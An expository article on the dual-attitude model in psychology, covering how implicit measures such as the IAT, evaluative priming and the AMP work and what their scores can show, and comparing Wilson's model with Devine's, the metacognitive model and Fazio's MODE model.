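# Dual attitudes: whether an old evaluation survives beneath a new one

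## Attitudes and how they are measured

An attitude, in psychology, is a person's evaluation of something as good or bad. Psychologists call the thing being evaluated the attitude object, and it can be nearly anything, including a politician, a neighbour, a kind of cake or oneself. In 2000, the psychologists Timothy Wilson, Samuel Lindsey and Tonya Schooler proposed that when an attitude changes, the new one (A2) can override the old one (A1) without erasing it. The person then has two evaluations of the same object, or dual attitudes. Most theories had not addressed what happens to A1, and the usual assumption was that A2 replaces it.

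Someone who grew up disliking dogs may now sincerely say she likes them. If the old dislike (A1) is still in her memory, asking her will not reveal it, because she will report the new attitude (A2). Researchers have therefore built several tests meant to measure an evaluation without asking for it, and much of the evidence on whether A1 survives comes from them. How much that evidence is worth depends on how the tests work and on what besides an old evaluation can change their scores.

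### Explicit and implicit evaluations

Psychologists disagree about what an attitude is. March, Olson and Fazio (2018) define attitudes as positive and negative evaluations stored in memory. Schwarz (2007) prefers to treat them as evaluative judgments that people form when they need one. The difference matters for Wilson's question because if people form a new judgment each time, there is no stored A1 to survive. Tests alone cannot show which view is right, since each records a response at one moment, which is consistent with both.

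An explicit evaluation is what a person reports when asked and given time to answer. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, used two typical ways of asking. One was a five-point item running from "I strongly prefer young people to old people" to the reverse. The other was a pair of "feeling thermometers", on which people rated their warmth towards each group from 0 to 10. The score was the difference between the two ratings.

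An implicit evaluation is one that researchers infer from fast responses that are hard to control. An implicit measure is a test that yields such an evaluation from response speed, errors or misattributed feelings. In 1995 Anthony Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji described implicit cognition as traces of experience that people do not identify through introspection, and many researchers and journalists went on to treat "implicit" and "unconscious" as synonyms. Gödderz (2023), in *Tell Me Your Biases*, uses "implicit" and "explicit" to describe how a researcher obtained the evaluation, and treats whether the person is aware of it as a separate question to be settled by experiment.

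### The Implicit Association Test

The Implicit Association Test, or IAT, is a sorting task on a computer. Words and pictures appear one at a time, and the person sorts them with two keys as fast as possible. The version that Greenwald and colleagues built for the US presidential election of 2000, between George W. Bush and Al Gore, had this standard form:

| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
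|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Bush | Gore |
| 2 | 20 | Pleasant words | Unpleasant words |
| 3 | 20 | Pleasant words, Bush | Unpleasant words, Gore |
| 4 | 40 | Pleasant words, Bush | Unpleasant words, Gore |
| 5 | 20 | Gore | Bush |
| 6 | 20 | Pleasant words, Gore | Unpleasant words, Bush |
| 7 | 40 | Pleasant words, Gore | Unpleasant words, Bush |

Someone who prefers Bush should find blocks 3 and 4 easy, because that person associates the things that share a key, and should respond more slowly in blocks 6 and 7. Half the participants complete the two pairings in the opposite order.

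The scoring turns that slowing into a number. Suppose someone averages 700 milliseconds per response in block 4 and 850 in block 7. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the response times scatter, is 300 milliseconds across all of that person's trials in the two blocks together. Then

(850 − 700) / 300 = 0.5

in favour of Bush. The program repeats the calculation for blocks 3 and 6 and averages the two results, so if those blocks also give 0.5, the person's score is 0.5. Before any of this it discards responses slower than ten seconds, and it drops people who answered in under 300 milliseconds on more than a tenth of trials. (In the election data, such people made errors on 36 per cent of trials, against 9 per cent for everyone else.) Errors also cost time. In one version of the scoring, the program replaces the time of a wrong response with the block's average plus 600 milliseconds.

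Dividing by the standard deviation corrects for the bigger gaps that slower people show. A second person who takes 1,400 and 1,700 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 600, has a gap twice as wide as the first person's but the same score of 0.5. Under the older scoring method, slower people got more extreme scores whatever their attitudes, and the correlations between slowness and extremity averaged between .16 and .30 across four IATs. The new method brought those correlations close to zero.

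A score of 0.5 means only that Bush goes with "pleasant" more easily than Gore does. Someone who likes Bush could get the same score as someone who dislikes both men but dislikes Gore more. To test whether the woman in the earlier example still dislikes dogs, an experimenter would have to compare dogs with something else, and the choice would affect the result.

### Evaluative priming

Evaluative priming does not use the shared keys. The person briefly sees a picture or word, called the prime, and then classifies an adjective as good or bad. Fazio (2001), in *On the automatic activation of associated evaluations*, gives the example of someone who dislikes cockroaches. Seeing the word "cockroach" speeds up that person's judgment that "disgusting" is bad, compared with the judgment that "appealing" is good.

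Fazio, Jackson and colleagues (1995), in *Variability in Automatic Activation as an Unobtrusive Measure of Racial Attitudes*, turned this into a test for individuals. Students first classified 24 adjectives twice each with no prime, and their average time for each adjective became their baseline. In the later priming task, a photograph of a face appeared for 315 milliseconds, and an adjective followed 135 milliseconds after the face disappeared. If a student's baseline for "disgusting" was 600 milliseconds and the response after a certain face took 560, the face had sped up the response by 40 milliseconds. Each Black face was matched with a White face, and the same adjectives followed both. A student's score indicated a negative attitude toward Black people if Black faces sped up responses to negative adjectives more than White faces did, and White faces sped up responses to positive adjectives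 more. As a cover story, the researchers told students that the experiment concerned word meaning as an automatic skill and that they should remember the faces for a later test.

There are two reasons to think the effect is automatic. Fazio points out that good and bad adjectives followed liked and disliked things equally often, so the prime did not predict the adjective, and working out one's opinion of the prime brought no advantage. The stronger reason is that the effect appeared when the adjective followed 300 milliseconds after the onset of the prime, but not when it followed after 1,000 milliseconds. Deliberate thought should have benefited from the extra time.

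### The Affect Misattribution Procedure

The Affect Misattribution Procedure, or AMP, measures attitudes by what people answer, not how fast they answer. *Affect Misattribution Paradigm* (Payne, 2007) describes a sequence in which a photograph appears for 75 milliseconds, then a blank screen for 125, then a Chinese pictograph for 100. The person ignores the photograph and says whether the pictograph is pleasant or unpleasant. Most people who cannot read Chinese have no strong view about a pictograph, and the feeling the photograph has just evoked influences their answer. A person who calls more pictographs pleasant after photographs of one politician than after photographs of another evaluates the first politician more favourably.

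In *An inkblot for attitudes*, Payne, Cheng and colleagues (2005) found that the AMP produced large effects with high reliability, and that warning people to avoid bias did not change the results. Payne reports a correlation of .65 between the AMP and explicit attitudes, well above what is usual for the IAT. Nosek, in *Moderators of the Relationship Between Implicit and Explicit Evaluation*, measured preferences between 57 pairs of objects and found an average correlation of .36 between implicit and explicit preferences. The format may explain part of the gap, since the AMP, like a questionnaire, asks people to call something pleasant or unpleasant.

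Some researchers suspect that people taking the AMP know the photograph is swaying them. Kurdi, Melnikoff and colleagues (2023), in *The Affect Misattribution Procedure (AMP) Measures Evaluations without Intention or Awareness*, ran seven experiments with 2,350 people. The size of the effect correlated with people's reports of having been influenced, but the researchers concluded that the procedure works without intention or awareness.

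### What a score cannot show by itself

No implicit measure isolates one mental process. This is the most basic of several reasons not to treat an implicit score as a direct measure of A1.

In evaluative priming, the negativity that "cockroach" arouses might make the word "disgusting" easier to read, or it might ready the finger for the key marked "bad" without affecting reading. Fazio suspects that both happen. There is good evidence for the effect on the response. In an experiment by Klinger and colleagues that he reviews, people had to say whether the second word named something animate, so that good and bad no longer matched the keys, and the evaluative effect disappeared. The IAT picks up things that have nothing to do with evaluation. Whichever pairing comes first tends to look stronger, because practice at it interferes with the other, and people who have taken an IAT before get milder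 scores. Greenwald and colleagues could reduce the effect of order with extra practice trials but could not completely remove the effect of experience. They advised caution with before-and-after comparisons. This is a problem for studying attitude change, because a milder score on the second test could mean that the evaluation has changed, or only that the person has taken the test before.

Different implicit measures also do not always agree. Olson and Fazio (2003), in *Relations Between Implicit Measures of Prejudice*, gave White participants a priming task with Black and White faces and then an IAT. The priming scores correlated with the IAT scores only in the version of the priming task that encouraged participants to categorise the faces by race. The IAT always makes people sort by category, so it may be measuring an evaluation of the category "Black people", while priming picks up reactions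 to particular faces, which can differ from that evaluation.

Two measures can also agree because they share a source of error. *Willful Incompetence* (2025), a post on Replication Index, a blog critical of research practice in this field, compares this to leaving two thermometers in the sun. They will agree with each other better than with a thermometer in the shade, but both will give the wrong air temperature. The post reanalyses the correlations among four implicit tasks for racial bias from a 2025 paper. It argues that two of the tasks, both IATs, agreed partly because they used the same method, and so looked more valid than they were.

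One person's score is also imprecise. When Greenwald and colleagues scored two parts of the same IAT separately, the parts correlated at about .6 on average, ranging from about .5 for a test on age to about .75 for one on the election. The whole test is more reliable because it is longer (the standard correction for length gives roughly .75), but that figure is for a single sitting and doesn't account for day-to-day change. This level of reliability is acceptable for comparing the averages of two large groups, but it is a poor basis for telling one person whether an old attitude is still there.

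A score might also reflect the culture's evaluation rather than the person's own. Patricia Devine argued in 1989 that prejudiced and unprejudiced people know the same cultural stereotypes, that these come to mind automatically in both, and that the two groups differ only in the beliefs they apply afterwards. On that view, an automatic response reflects the culture more than the person, so scores should not differ meaningfully between people. Fazio and colleagues designed their priming study partly to test this. Black and White students scored differently, and the differences among White students correlated with other race-related judgments and behaviour, though how well implicit scores predict behaviour in general is disputed. The study included only eight Black students, so the differences among the White students are the stronger evidence.

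Those results show that personal attitudes influence the scores, but they don't rule out other influences. A negative score from someone who has come to think well of a group could reflect either their old attitude or their knowledge of what others around them think. One way to avoid this ambiguity is to use attitude objects for which no cultural opinion exists, such as invented people or nonsense words, and teach participants in the laboratory to like or dislike them.

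### Whether people know their own implicit evaluations

If implicit evaluations were unconscious, people should not be able to predict their scores on tests that measure them. Adam Hahn and colleagues tested this in 2014. Participants rated social groups on feeling thermometers, predicted their results on five IATs, and then took the tests. The IATs compared Black people, Latinos, Asians, children and celebrities with ordinary White adults. Within each participant, the five predictions correlated with the five scores at .54 on average.

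Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn (2024), in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, pooled 17 published and unpublished studies that used the same procedure. People predicted the pattern of their results in all 17, with an average correlation of .56 after correction. They did better in the laboratory (.61) than online (.37), and students did better than the general public. The meta-analysis is good evidence that the effect is stable across samples and countries. It is weaker evidence that an independent group would find an effect of the same size, because Hahn ran or closely supervised all the studies.

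People could predict the order of their own reactions, such as whether they would react more negatively to one group than to another. They were worse at judging how biased they were compared with other people. Gödderz (spelled Goedderz in English) reports that participants in the 2014 studies thought on average that they were less biased than the average participant, which cannot be true of everyone. This may be part of why people so often express surprise at their IAT results. Gödderz's explanation is that people can introspect on these reactions but rarely attend to them until someone asks.

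Anyone who knows which groups a society looks down on can make a decent guess at an IAT result without looking inward, so participants may have been relying on general knowledge. Hahn's group checked this by swapping predictions between participants. A random stranger's predictions forecast a person's scores to some extent, so shared knowledge played a part, but the person's own predictions did better. Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022), in *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, found the same with IATs on gender stereotypes. In *Awareness and Calibration*, people could also predict their results for baked goods, where there is less of a social norm to guide them, with an average within-person correlation of .41.

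The swap does not answer the objection, though, because people have another source of private information, their own explicit evaluation, such as how much they think they like cake. If implicit and explicit evaluations mostly agree, people can use their explicit evaluations to predict their implicit ones fairly well without any insight into the latter. Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris, in *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes*, made the broader point that all the tests so far had used familiar targets, about which participants already knew a lot.

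The eight experiments in *Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined*, with 6,794 participants, were designed to rule out both routes. Participants learned about unfamiliar targets in a way that pushed their implicit and explicit evaluations in opposite directions, then predicted their implicit results. On average, their predictions followed their explicit evaluations and so went in the wrong direction. Predictions tracked implicit scores with a coefficient of .35 among participants whose implicit and explicit evaluations agreed, but only .06 among those whose evaluations differed. The pattern held with both the IAT and evaluative priming.

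A revised version of the same work, *Unconscious mental content in implicit evaluation*, calls the accuracy "low to non-existent" and again treats unconscious content as a possibility. *The Explicit Anchor* reports three experiments with 3,182 people that used nonsense words and had a similar result. Predictions were accurate when the explicit evaluation was a valid cue and fell below chance when it was not. This is what one would expect if people start from their explicit evaluation and adjust from there.

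The earlier findings may not have been an illusion. In the meta-analysis by Goedderz and colleagues, predictions matched IAT scores better than thermometer ratings did, and once predictions were in the model, the ratings had no further positive relationship with the scores. People who based their predictions only on their explicit evaluations should not be this accurate, although cultural knowledge might explain the additional accuracy. Andreychik and Bayha (2025), in *Examining the Processes Underlying Accurate Prediction of Implicit Attitudes*, flashed an unfamiliar stimulus too briefly for people to notice, either 30 times or not at all. Only people who had the 30 exposures accurately predicted their implicit evaluation of it. However, this was a single study of 204 people, presented as a poster, while the contrary evidence comes from eleven experiments with nearly ten thousand people.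 It also did not test cases where implicit and explicit evaluations conflict, which is where predictions in the larger studies were inaccurate.

That last condition is the relevant one for Wilson's question. If A1 survives under A2, the person's implicit and explicit evaluations differ by definition, and on present evidence people are worst at predicting their implicit evaluations when the two differ. The woman who now likes dogs may sincerely report that her old dislike is gone, but her report would be weak evidence of whether it is.

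## The dual-attitude model and its claims

Wilson, Lindsey and Schooler made five claims about people like the woman who used to dislike dogs:

1. Two attitudes toward the same object, one implicit and one explicit, can coexist in memory.
2. The implicit attitude comes to mind automatically. Retrieving the explicit one takes motivation and cognitive capacity, meaning free attention and time. If the person retrieves it, it overrides the implicit attitude. If not, the person reports the implicit one.
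3. Even when the explicit attitude governs what people report, the implicit attitude influences responses that they cannot control, or that they don't regard as expressing an attitude and so don't try to control.
4. Explicit attitudes change fairly easily. Implicit attitudes change slowly, as old habits do.
5. Having dual attitudes is not the same as being ambivalent.

In the woman's case, A1 is the implicit attitude and A2 the explicit one. When she has time to think, she will tell a friend that she likes dogs, but if she has to answer instantly while busy with something else, she may say that she doesn't. Wilson and colleagues drew on experiments with speeded responses for this claim. In both situations she may lean away from the dog, because she isn't monitoring how she sits. A persuasive friend could change A2 in an afternoon, but she might need many good encounters with dogs before she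 stops leaning away.

The claim that two attitudes can coexist is hard to refute, because one well-documented case would establish it and repeated failures to find one would not disprove it. The claim that implicit attitudes change slowly is easier to refute, since it is a generalisation and implicit evaluations that reversed within minutes would count against it. If it is true, it affects much earlier research because, as Wilson and colleagues pointed out, studies with only explicit measures may have exaggerated how easily people change their attitudes.

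The model's definition of an implicit attitude stressed that people do not know where the attitude came from and cannot stop it from arising (Wilson and Dunn, 2004, *Self-Knowledge*). They may or may not know that they have it. If a spaniel bit the woman when she was six and she remembers it well, then on a strict reading her flinch would not express an implicit attitude, even though it is a very clear case of an old evaluation beneath a new one. None of the five claims depends on the origin being unknown, so it seems best to drop that condition.

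In *The Meta–Cognitive Model (MCM) of Attitudes*, Petty, Briñol and DeMarree (2007) present a rival theory in which people tag their evaluations as true or false. They also list three assumptions common among dual-attitude theorists. The first, which they attribute to Wilson's group among others, is that the two attitudes have separate representations in memory. The second is that the attitudes come from different processes, with implicit attitudes growing out of repeated pairings and explicit ones out of thinking about arguments. The third is that they operate in different situations, so they rarely interact. The five claims don't require the second assumption, since they could all hold even if the woman had reasoned her way into disliking dogs.

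Separate representations are hard to demonstrate. Greenwald and Nosek, in *Attitudinal Dissociation*, call the hypothesis controversial and note that psychologists use the word "dissociation" loosely. Its meanings range from a weak correlation between two measures to two mutually unaware persons occupying one brain. A weak correlation is easy to find, but one stored evaluation measured by two imprecise tests could also produce it.

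### Devine's dissociation model of prejudice

The idea that a slower response can replace an automatic one came from research on attention and memory. Devine (1989) applied it to prejudice in *Stereotypes and Prejudice* and illustrated it with an experiment that Neely published in 1977. Participants saw one word and then a second string of letters, and decided whether the second string was a word. Neely told some of them to expect the name of a bird after "body". When the gap between them was 250 milliseconds, "body" still sped up responses to words such as "arm", whatever the instructions. With a gap of 2,000 milliseconds, participants had enough time to replace the old association with the new expectation, and they responded faster to bird names and more slowly to words they did not expect.

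Devine proposed that stereotypes are well-practiced associations, like the one between "body" and "arm". Children learn them before they are able to question them, so by the time they form their own beliefs, the stereotypes have had years more use. As a result, a stereotype comes to mind even in people who reject it. To respond without prejudice, they have to inhibit the stereotype and deliberately call up their own belief, and both take attention.

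Devine tested this in three studies. In the first, 40 White students listed the contents of the cultural stereotype of Black people, whether or not they believed it, and then filled in a prejudice questionnaire. The lists from the more and less prejudiced halves did not differ significantly, and two judges could not tell from a list which half its writer belonged to. But the study was too small to establish that the two halves knew the stereotype equally well. Laziness appeared on 75 per cent of the lists from less prejudiced students and 55 per cent of those from more prejudiced ones, and even that gap was not significant with about 20 people in each half.

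In the second study, Devine tried to activate the stereotype without people noticing. She gave the questionnaire to 483 students and recruited from the top and bottom thirds. In the main test, 78 White students pressed a button to show whether a flash had appeared to the left or right of a dot. Each flash was a word, shown for 80 milliseconds before a jumble of letters covered it. For some students 80 of the 100 words related to the stereotype, and for the others 20 did. Twelve other students, who had to guess each word as it appeared, got 20 right out of 1,200. The students in the main test then read about Donald, a man of unspecified race who, among other things, refuses to pay his rent until his apartment is repainted. On a scale from 0 to 10, those shown 80 stereotype-related words rated him 7.52 for hostility, against 6.87 for those shown 20. The effect did not differ significantly between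 more and less prejudiced students. No word in the list referred directly to hostility, so Devine concluded that the idea of hostility had come from the stereotype.

Locke, MacLeod and Walker (1994), in *Automatic and controlled activation of stereotypes*, criticised Devine's evidence on several grounds and devised a different method. One problem is that the word lists contained names for the group, but also words such as "lazy", "ghetto" and "welfare". Devine wanted to show that a reminder of the group is enough to activate the stereotype in everyone, but the students had also seen parts of the stereotype.

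In the third study students listed their thoughts deliberately. Only the less prejudiced ones replaced stereotyped thoughts with thoughts about equality.

Wilson's model has the same structure as Devine's, with an older response that comes first and a newer one that takes effort. In Devine's model, however, an unprejudiced person's older response may reflect a prejudiced view they never held. A person changes their mind only when they reject a view they once accepted. Petty and colleagues distinguish such views from other associations a person might reject, including those absorbed from the culture and those that record somebody else's opinion.

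Devine's second study also did not measure an attitude in the sense of a general evaluation of something as good or bad. The words made Donald seem more hostile, but they did not affect ratings on traits unrelated to hostility, such as boring or conceited (5.89 with 20 stereotype-related words and 6.00 with 80). The students seem to have had a specific idea in mind rather than a general dislike, so the study is better evidence for lingering associations than for lingering attitudes.

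### Four kinds of dual attitude

Wilson and colleagues described four kinds of dual attitude: motivated overriding, automatic overriding, repression and independent systems. They differ in whether the person knows of the implicit attitude and in how much effort it takes to override it.

Motivated overriding is closest to what Devine described. For example, a man's family taught him to look down on people from a neighbouring town, but he now thinks this was unfair. When he hears their accent, he still feels a flash of contempt, recognises it and sets it aside. He knows about both attitudes, and overriding the older one takes effort.

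Trying to suppress unwanted thoughts can make them easier to bring to mind. Wilson and Dunn describe an experiment in which Macrae and colleagues asked people to write about a day in the life of a skinhead without thinking in stereotypes. These people wrote less stereotyped passages than those not given this instruction, but afterwards they were faster to recognise words related to the stereotype and chose to keep a greater distance from a skinhead. The evidence is indirect, since avoiding certain thoughts during a writing task differs from adopting a new attitude.

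In automatic overriding, the newer attitude comes to mind so readily that there is no struggle, and the person notices the older one only when the override fails. The woman with the dogs may be an example. She could go years without any sign of her old dislike, until a dog startled her while she was thinking about something else. Motivated overriding might become automatic with practice. Wilson and Dunn cite work by Moskowitz and colleagues suggesting that people who keep suppressing prejudiced thoughts successfully can come to do so automatically.

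Repression also leaves the person unaware of A1, in this case because A1 is too distressing to acknowledge. A son who looks after his sick mother might resent her but be unable to admit it to himself. He sincerely says that he is devoted to her, yet he keeps forgetting to return her calls. Repression is the hardest of the four to demonstrate. According to Wilson and Dunn, a researcher would have to show that the person has a motive to keep the feeling out of awareness, unconsciously tries to do so, and succeeds, and also that the feeling still influences the person and that the person could become aware of it again. They found some support for each condition, with the least for the attempt being unconscious, but no single study that established all five.

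When the two systems are independent, they evaluate the same thing separately. People cannot access one of them through introspection, though they are not keeping it out of awareness. Wilson and Dunn compare this with perception. After a long run, joggers describe a hill as steeper than they otherwise would, but they can still tilt a board accurately to match its slope. In everyday life, a man may speak well of himself and mean it, yet fidget whenever the conversation turns to him. In a study of interviews about emotional health, people's self-reported anxiety was related to their explicit self-esteem, while the nervousness the interviewer saw was related to their implicit self-esteem.

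If the two evaluations come from independent systems, neither has to be older than the other. A man may have both thought well of himself and felt uneasy about himself since childhood, without ever changing his mind. A researcher who finds a gap between someone's implicit and explicit evaluations therefore also needs evidence that the person once held the old attitude before concluding that it has survived.

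Motivated overriding is the only kind of dual attitude in which the person knows about A1 the whole time. It may not be the usual kind. If participants in the experiments with unfamiliar targets had noticed a negative reaction and set it aside, they should have predicted their implicit results better than they did. But their evaluations were only minutes old, and people may know more about a dislike they have struggled with for years.

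### Mixed feelings, hidden opinions and habits

Wilson and colleagues distinguished dual attitudes from ambivalence. An ambivalent person, such as someone who finds an old friend both very funny and very unreliable, can bring both evaluations to mind when asked about the friend and may feel torn. A person with dual attitudes instead reports whichever attitude is more accessible at the time and doesn't feel a conflict.

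If the dual-attitude model is right, people whose implicit and explicit attitudes differ should not show the usual signs of ambivalence. Smith (2010), in *Consequences of discrepant implicit and explicit attitudes*, looked for these signs in five studies. In the first, participants completed several measures of ambivalence on four topics. The measures were related to one another and to mood, but the gap between implicit and explicit attitudes was related to neither ambivalence nor mood. In data on 95 topics, people with such a gap were no less certain of their attitudes. People with discrepant attitudes toward maths and liberal arts did take longer over a maths test, but they felt no less confident about how they had done.

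These results support the distinction, but they rely on finding no relationship. The difference between two scores contains the measurement error of both, and an imprecise measure will correlate weakly with almost anything. The consistency across 95 topics makes the results more convincing but doesn't remove this problem.

Hiding an opinion also differs from having dual attitudes. An employee who thinks the manager's plan is foolish but praises it in a meeting has one attitude and misreports it. Wilson and Dunn present this as the main alternative explanation for why implicit and explicit measures disagree. On this account, people have a single attitude, and implicit measures detect it even when people hide it. If so, the disagreement should disappear on topics people have no reason to lie about, yet researchers have found it for attitudes toward fruit and bugs. Dual-attitude theorists also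 reject the assumption that one of the two attitudes must be the "true" one, because each can guide a different kind of behaviour.

A single pair of scores is not enough to tell the two explanations apart. The employee and the woman with the dogs could both give a favourable answer to a direct question and get a negative score on an implicit measure. Petty and colleagues suggest that a person might mark a negative evaluation of a racial group as "inappropriate to express" while still endorsing it. That person would be like the employee, whereas the woman rejects her old evaluation as wrong.

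Habits are easier to rule out. A man who has moved his kitchen bin may go on dropping orange peel where it used to stand. The situation triggers the movement, and he has no favorable evaluation of that corner that could conflict with another. A former smoker who reaches for a pocket after dinner is a less clear case. The reach is a habit if only the movement remains, but the smoker has a dual attitude if cigarettes still seem pleasant, and the movement alone doesn't show which is true. Wilson and colleagues compared implicit attitudes to old habits in terms of how slowly they change. *Breaking the prejudice habit* (Forscher and Devine, 2014) extends the word "habit" to prejudice, which does involve evaluations, so the label alone doesn't show what has survived.

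### The glass floor, and whether people believe the surviving evaluation

The philosopher Tamar Gendler used the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass-floored walkway high above the canyon, as a hard case. Visitors know that it will hold them, but many are still frightened. The Christian Science Monitor's *At Grand Canyon skywalk, controversial twist on eco-tourism* reports that people hesitated where the floor turns to glass and that many admitted to feeling vertigo during their first steps.

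A visitor frightened on a glass walkway fits the definition of dual attitudes only loosely. The fear is an automatic negative evaluation, and the calmer view that there is nothing to worry about takes some effort to hold on to. Since the visitor feels the fear and steps forward anyway, the nearest of the four kinds is motivated overriding. But "it will hold me" is a judgment of fact, and someone can accept it while consistently disliking heights. A visitor who never thought the walkway was dangerous also hasn't changed their mind. And the fear can fade quickly, which one would not expect of an attitude that changes slowly. Some visitors were jumping up and down on the glass once they felt comfortable.

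In 2008, Gendler argued that the frightened visitor does not believe, at any level, that the walkway is unsafe. Beliefs respond to evidence, and this visitor is still frightened despite having ample evidence that the walkway is safe. Gendler called the visitor's state an "alief", a cluster in which a way of seeing the situation, a feeling and an urge to act come together automatically. Here it is something like seeing the drop, feeling dread and wanting to get off. By this account, the woman believes that dogs are good company but has an alief that makes her lean away from them.

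Eric Schwitzgebel thinks there is no simple answer in such cases. In his view, believing something means being disposed to act, feel and judge in many ways that fit it, and a person can have some of these dispositions without the others. His example is a professor who sincerely judges that all races are equally intelligent, but who is more surprised when a Black student says something clever than when a White student does. Schwitzgebel holds that it is not quite right to say either that she believes the races are equally intelligent or that she doesn't. The woman's view of dogs would also be in between if enough of her reactions went against what she says.

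Eric Mandelbaum argues that implicit attitudes are unconscious beliefs. He relies on evidence that they sometimes change the way beliefs do, for example by shifting more after a strong argument than a weak one. If they were only associations, the quality of an argument should make no difference. If he is right, the woman has two contradictory beliefs about dogs, one of which she cannot report.

The disagreement is partly about the word "belief". Devine defined beliefs as propositions that people endorse and accept as true, and by that definition the woman does not believe that dogs are bad. Mandelbaum says that she does because of how the old evaluation is stored and how it changes, which experiments can investigate. If a single good argument can reverse an implicit evaluation, that supports his account and counts against the claim that such evaluations change slowly.

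Even if Mandelbaum is right, the woman is not concealing a conviction. People who conceal a conviction endorse it, and they protect it by choosing their words and avoiding certain questions. The woman neither endorses nor protects her old dislike, and if she noticed it, she might offer to walk a neighbour's dog to get over it. Repression is closer to concealment because the son has a motive for hiding his resentment, but he is hiding it from himself and isn't trying to further it.

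The difference should also show in what changes a person's answer. The employee who praised the manager's plan will give a trusted friend a different opinion of it. The woman will tell a friend, a stranger or her diary that she likes dogs. If Wilson and colleagues are right, her answer is more likely to change when she is hurried or distracted than when she is with someone she trusts.

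## Rival accounts of what remains after a change of mind

A person's hurried answer can differ from a considered one for several reasons, and having two stored evaluations is only one of them. A woman who used to dislike dogs could have a single evaluation of them that she corrects before she speaks. Or she could have no stored evaluation and work out an answer each time from her feelings and beliefs. The claim that her old dislike survives would mean something different in each case, and different evidence would support it.

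### One object with two links

The nearest rival to Wilson's model is PAST ("Prior Attitudes are Still There"), which Petty and Jarvis presented in 1998. On this model, someone who changes their mind keeps the old evaluation but marks it as false. The metacognitive model extends the idea to any evaluation a person might reject, including one they never held themselves. "Metacognitive" refers to thoughts about thoughts, such as "I am confident that I like candy". Petty and colleagues call the mark a validity tag and suppose that people store it along with the evaluation. A tag can also express a degree of doubt, and an evaluation without a tag counts as true.

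In Wilson and colleagues' account, the woman has two separate representations of dogs. In the metacognitive model she has one, linked to both "good" and "bad", and the "bad" link is tagged as false. This explains why fast measures mostly miss the tag. Thinking of dogs brings "bad" to mind directly, but "that's false" comes to mind only through "bad", so it arrives later. The tag may also be weakly connected, because people often put less thought into rejecting an evaluation than into forming it. With enough practice, the tag could come to mind quickly enough for a fast measure to reflect it.

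Petty and colleagues explain the model using the example of a smoker who changes his mind. They give no formula, so the numbers below are only illustrative. Suppose that a fast measure records the strength of the good link minus the strength of the bad link, and a slow measure does the same but leaves out any link tagged "false".

| What has happened | Good link | Bad link | Fast measure | Slow measure |
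|---|---|---|---|---|
| He has always liked smoking | 0.8 | 0 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Health warnings convince him, but he still likes it too | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| He comes to reject his old liking | 0.8, tagged false | 0.5 | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| His dislike grows stronger | 0.8, tagged false | 1.0 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Alternatively, he rejects the warnings | 0.8 | 0.5, tagged false | +0.3 | +0.8 |

In the third row he sincerely says that smoking is bad (0 − 0.5 = −0.5), but a fast test suggests that he mildly likes it (0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3). Only the tag has been added to his memory since the row above, so the fast score is the same.

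In the fourth row the fast score has turned negative because the newer bad link outweighs the good link, which is still as strong as it was at the start. If the metacognitive model is right, an experimenter who reverses someone's score on an implicit measure cannot conclude from this that the old evaluation has been erased.

The last row reverses the usual case, with the newer evaluation on the fast measure and the older one on the slow measure. An advertising campaign shows the smoker photographs of blackened lungs, and he starts to feel disgust when he opens a packet. When a friend points out how manipulative the campaign is, the smoker resents it, rejects the disgust as the campaign's doing, and goes on saying that he likes smoking. If the photographs had been powerful enough to create a bad link of 1.0, his fast score would be −0.2 and his slow score +0.8. (If he later forgets why he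 rejected the campaign, his stated opinion may also turn against smoking, which psychologists call a sleeper effect.) So a researcher cannot assume that a fast measure shows the older attitude.

The weakest part of the model is the stored tag. Petty and colleagues acknowledge that there is no definitive research on it. They cite an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which people became more confident in a judgment after learning that someone else agreed with it. The gain was the same whether the researchers measured confidence immediately or 48 hours later. This shows confidence can last, but the participants may have remembered the other person's agreement and inferred their confidence from it again. The experiment also concerned judgments that people accepted, so it does not show that they store tags against judgments they reject.

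The metacognitive model is also hard to tell apart from the dual-attitude model. DeCoster and colleagues showed people photographs with statements such as "Sam is smart" or "Jack is not smart". Jack came out as intelligent on a fast measure and unintelligent on a slow one. DeCoster's group concluded that people had stored two attitudes in two memory systems, only one of which can handle the word "not". Petty and colleagues explain the same result with a single representation, in which Jack is linked to "smart" with a negation attached to the link.

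The two models differ over whether the old and new evaluations conflict. Evaluations in separate systems should rarely conflict, but if both are links from the same object, they can become active together, and the person may be under some strain without knowing it. Petty and colleagues call this implicit ambivalence. People who openly have mixed feelings about a topic tend to read about it more carefully, presumably to resolve those feelings, so implicit ambivalence might have the same effect.

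Briñol, Petty and Wheeler measured students' self-esteem with an IAT and a questionnaire, then had them read either strong or weak arguments for eating vegetables. Argument quality affected students' opinions more when the gap between their two self-esteem scores was larger, which is a sign of careful reading. This happened only when the message was presented as relevant to the students themselves. In another of their studies, people with a larger gap were quicker to associate themselves with words about doubt, but they did not report more uncertainty when asked directly.

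These results fit with Smith's failure to find a link between such gaps and reported ambivalence, since people would not report implicit ambivalence. They are harder to reconcile with two systems that never interact. But the results are correlational, and people with large gaps could read carefully because they differ from others in some other way. Also, nobody in these studies had changed their mind about themselves. Experiments that Petty's group published in 2006 are closer to a change of mind, because they created the gap by giving people one impression of someone and then contradicting it.

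### One evaluation, corrected by later thought

Fazio's MODE model, proposed in 1990, needs only one stored evaluation. The name comes from "Motivation and Opportunity as DEterminants" of how attitudes affect behaviour. Coming across an object activates the evaluation linked to it. A person can correct that first reaction if they have a reason to think further, such as a wish to be accurate or unprejudiced, and the time and mental energy to do so. If either motivation or opportunity is missing, the stored evaluation determines the response.

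Fazio and Olson's *The MODE model* describes an experiment published by Sanbonmatsu and Fazio in 1990. People read about two department stores and formed an overall impression of each. One store was better in general, but the other had the better camera department. They then imagined that they needed a camera and chose where to shop. Someone who relied on an overall impression would choose the store that was better overall, while someone who made the effort to recall the details would choose the one with better cameras. The researchers put half the participants under time pressure and led some to expect that they would have to explain their choice in public. People were more likely to choose the store with better cameras only when they both had time and expected to explain their choice.

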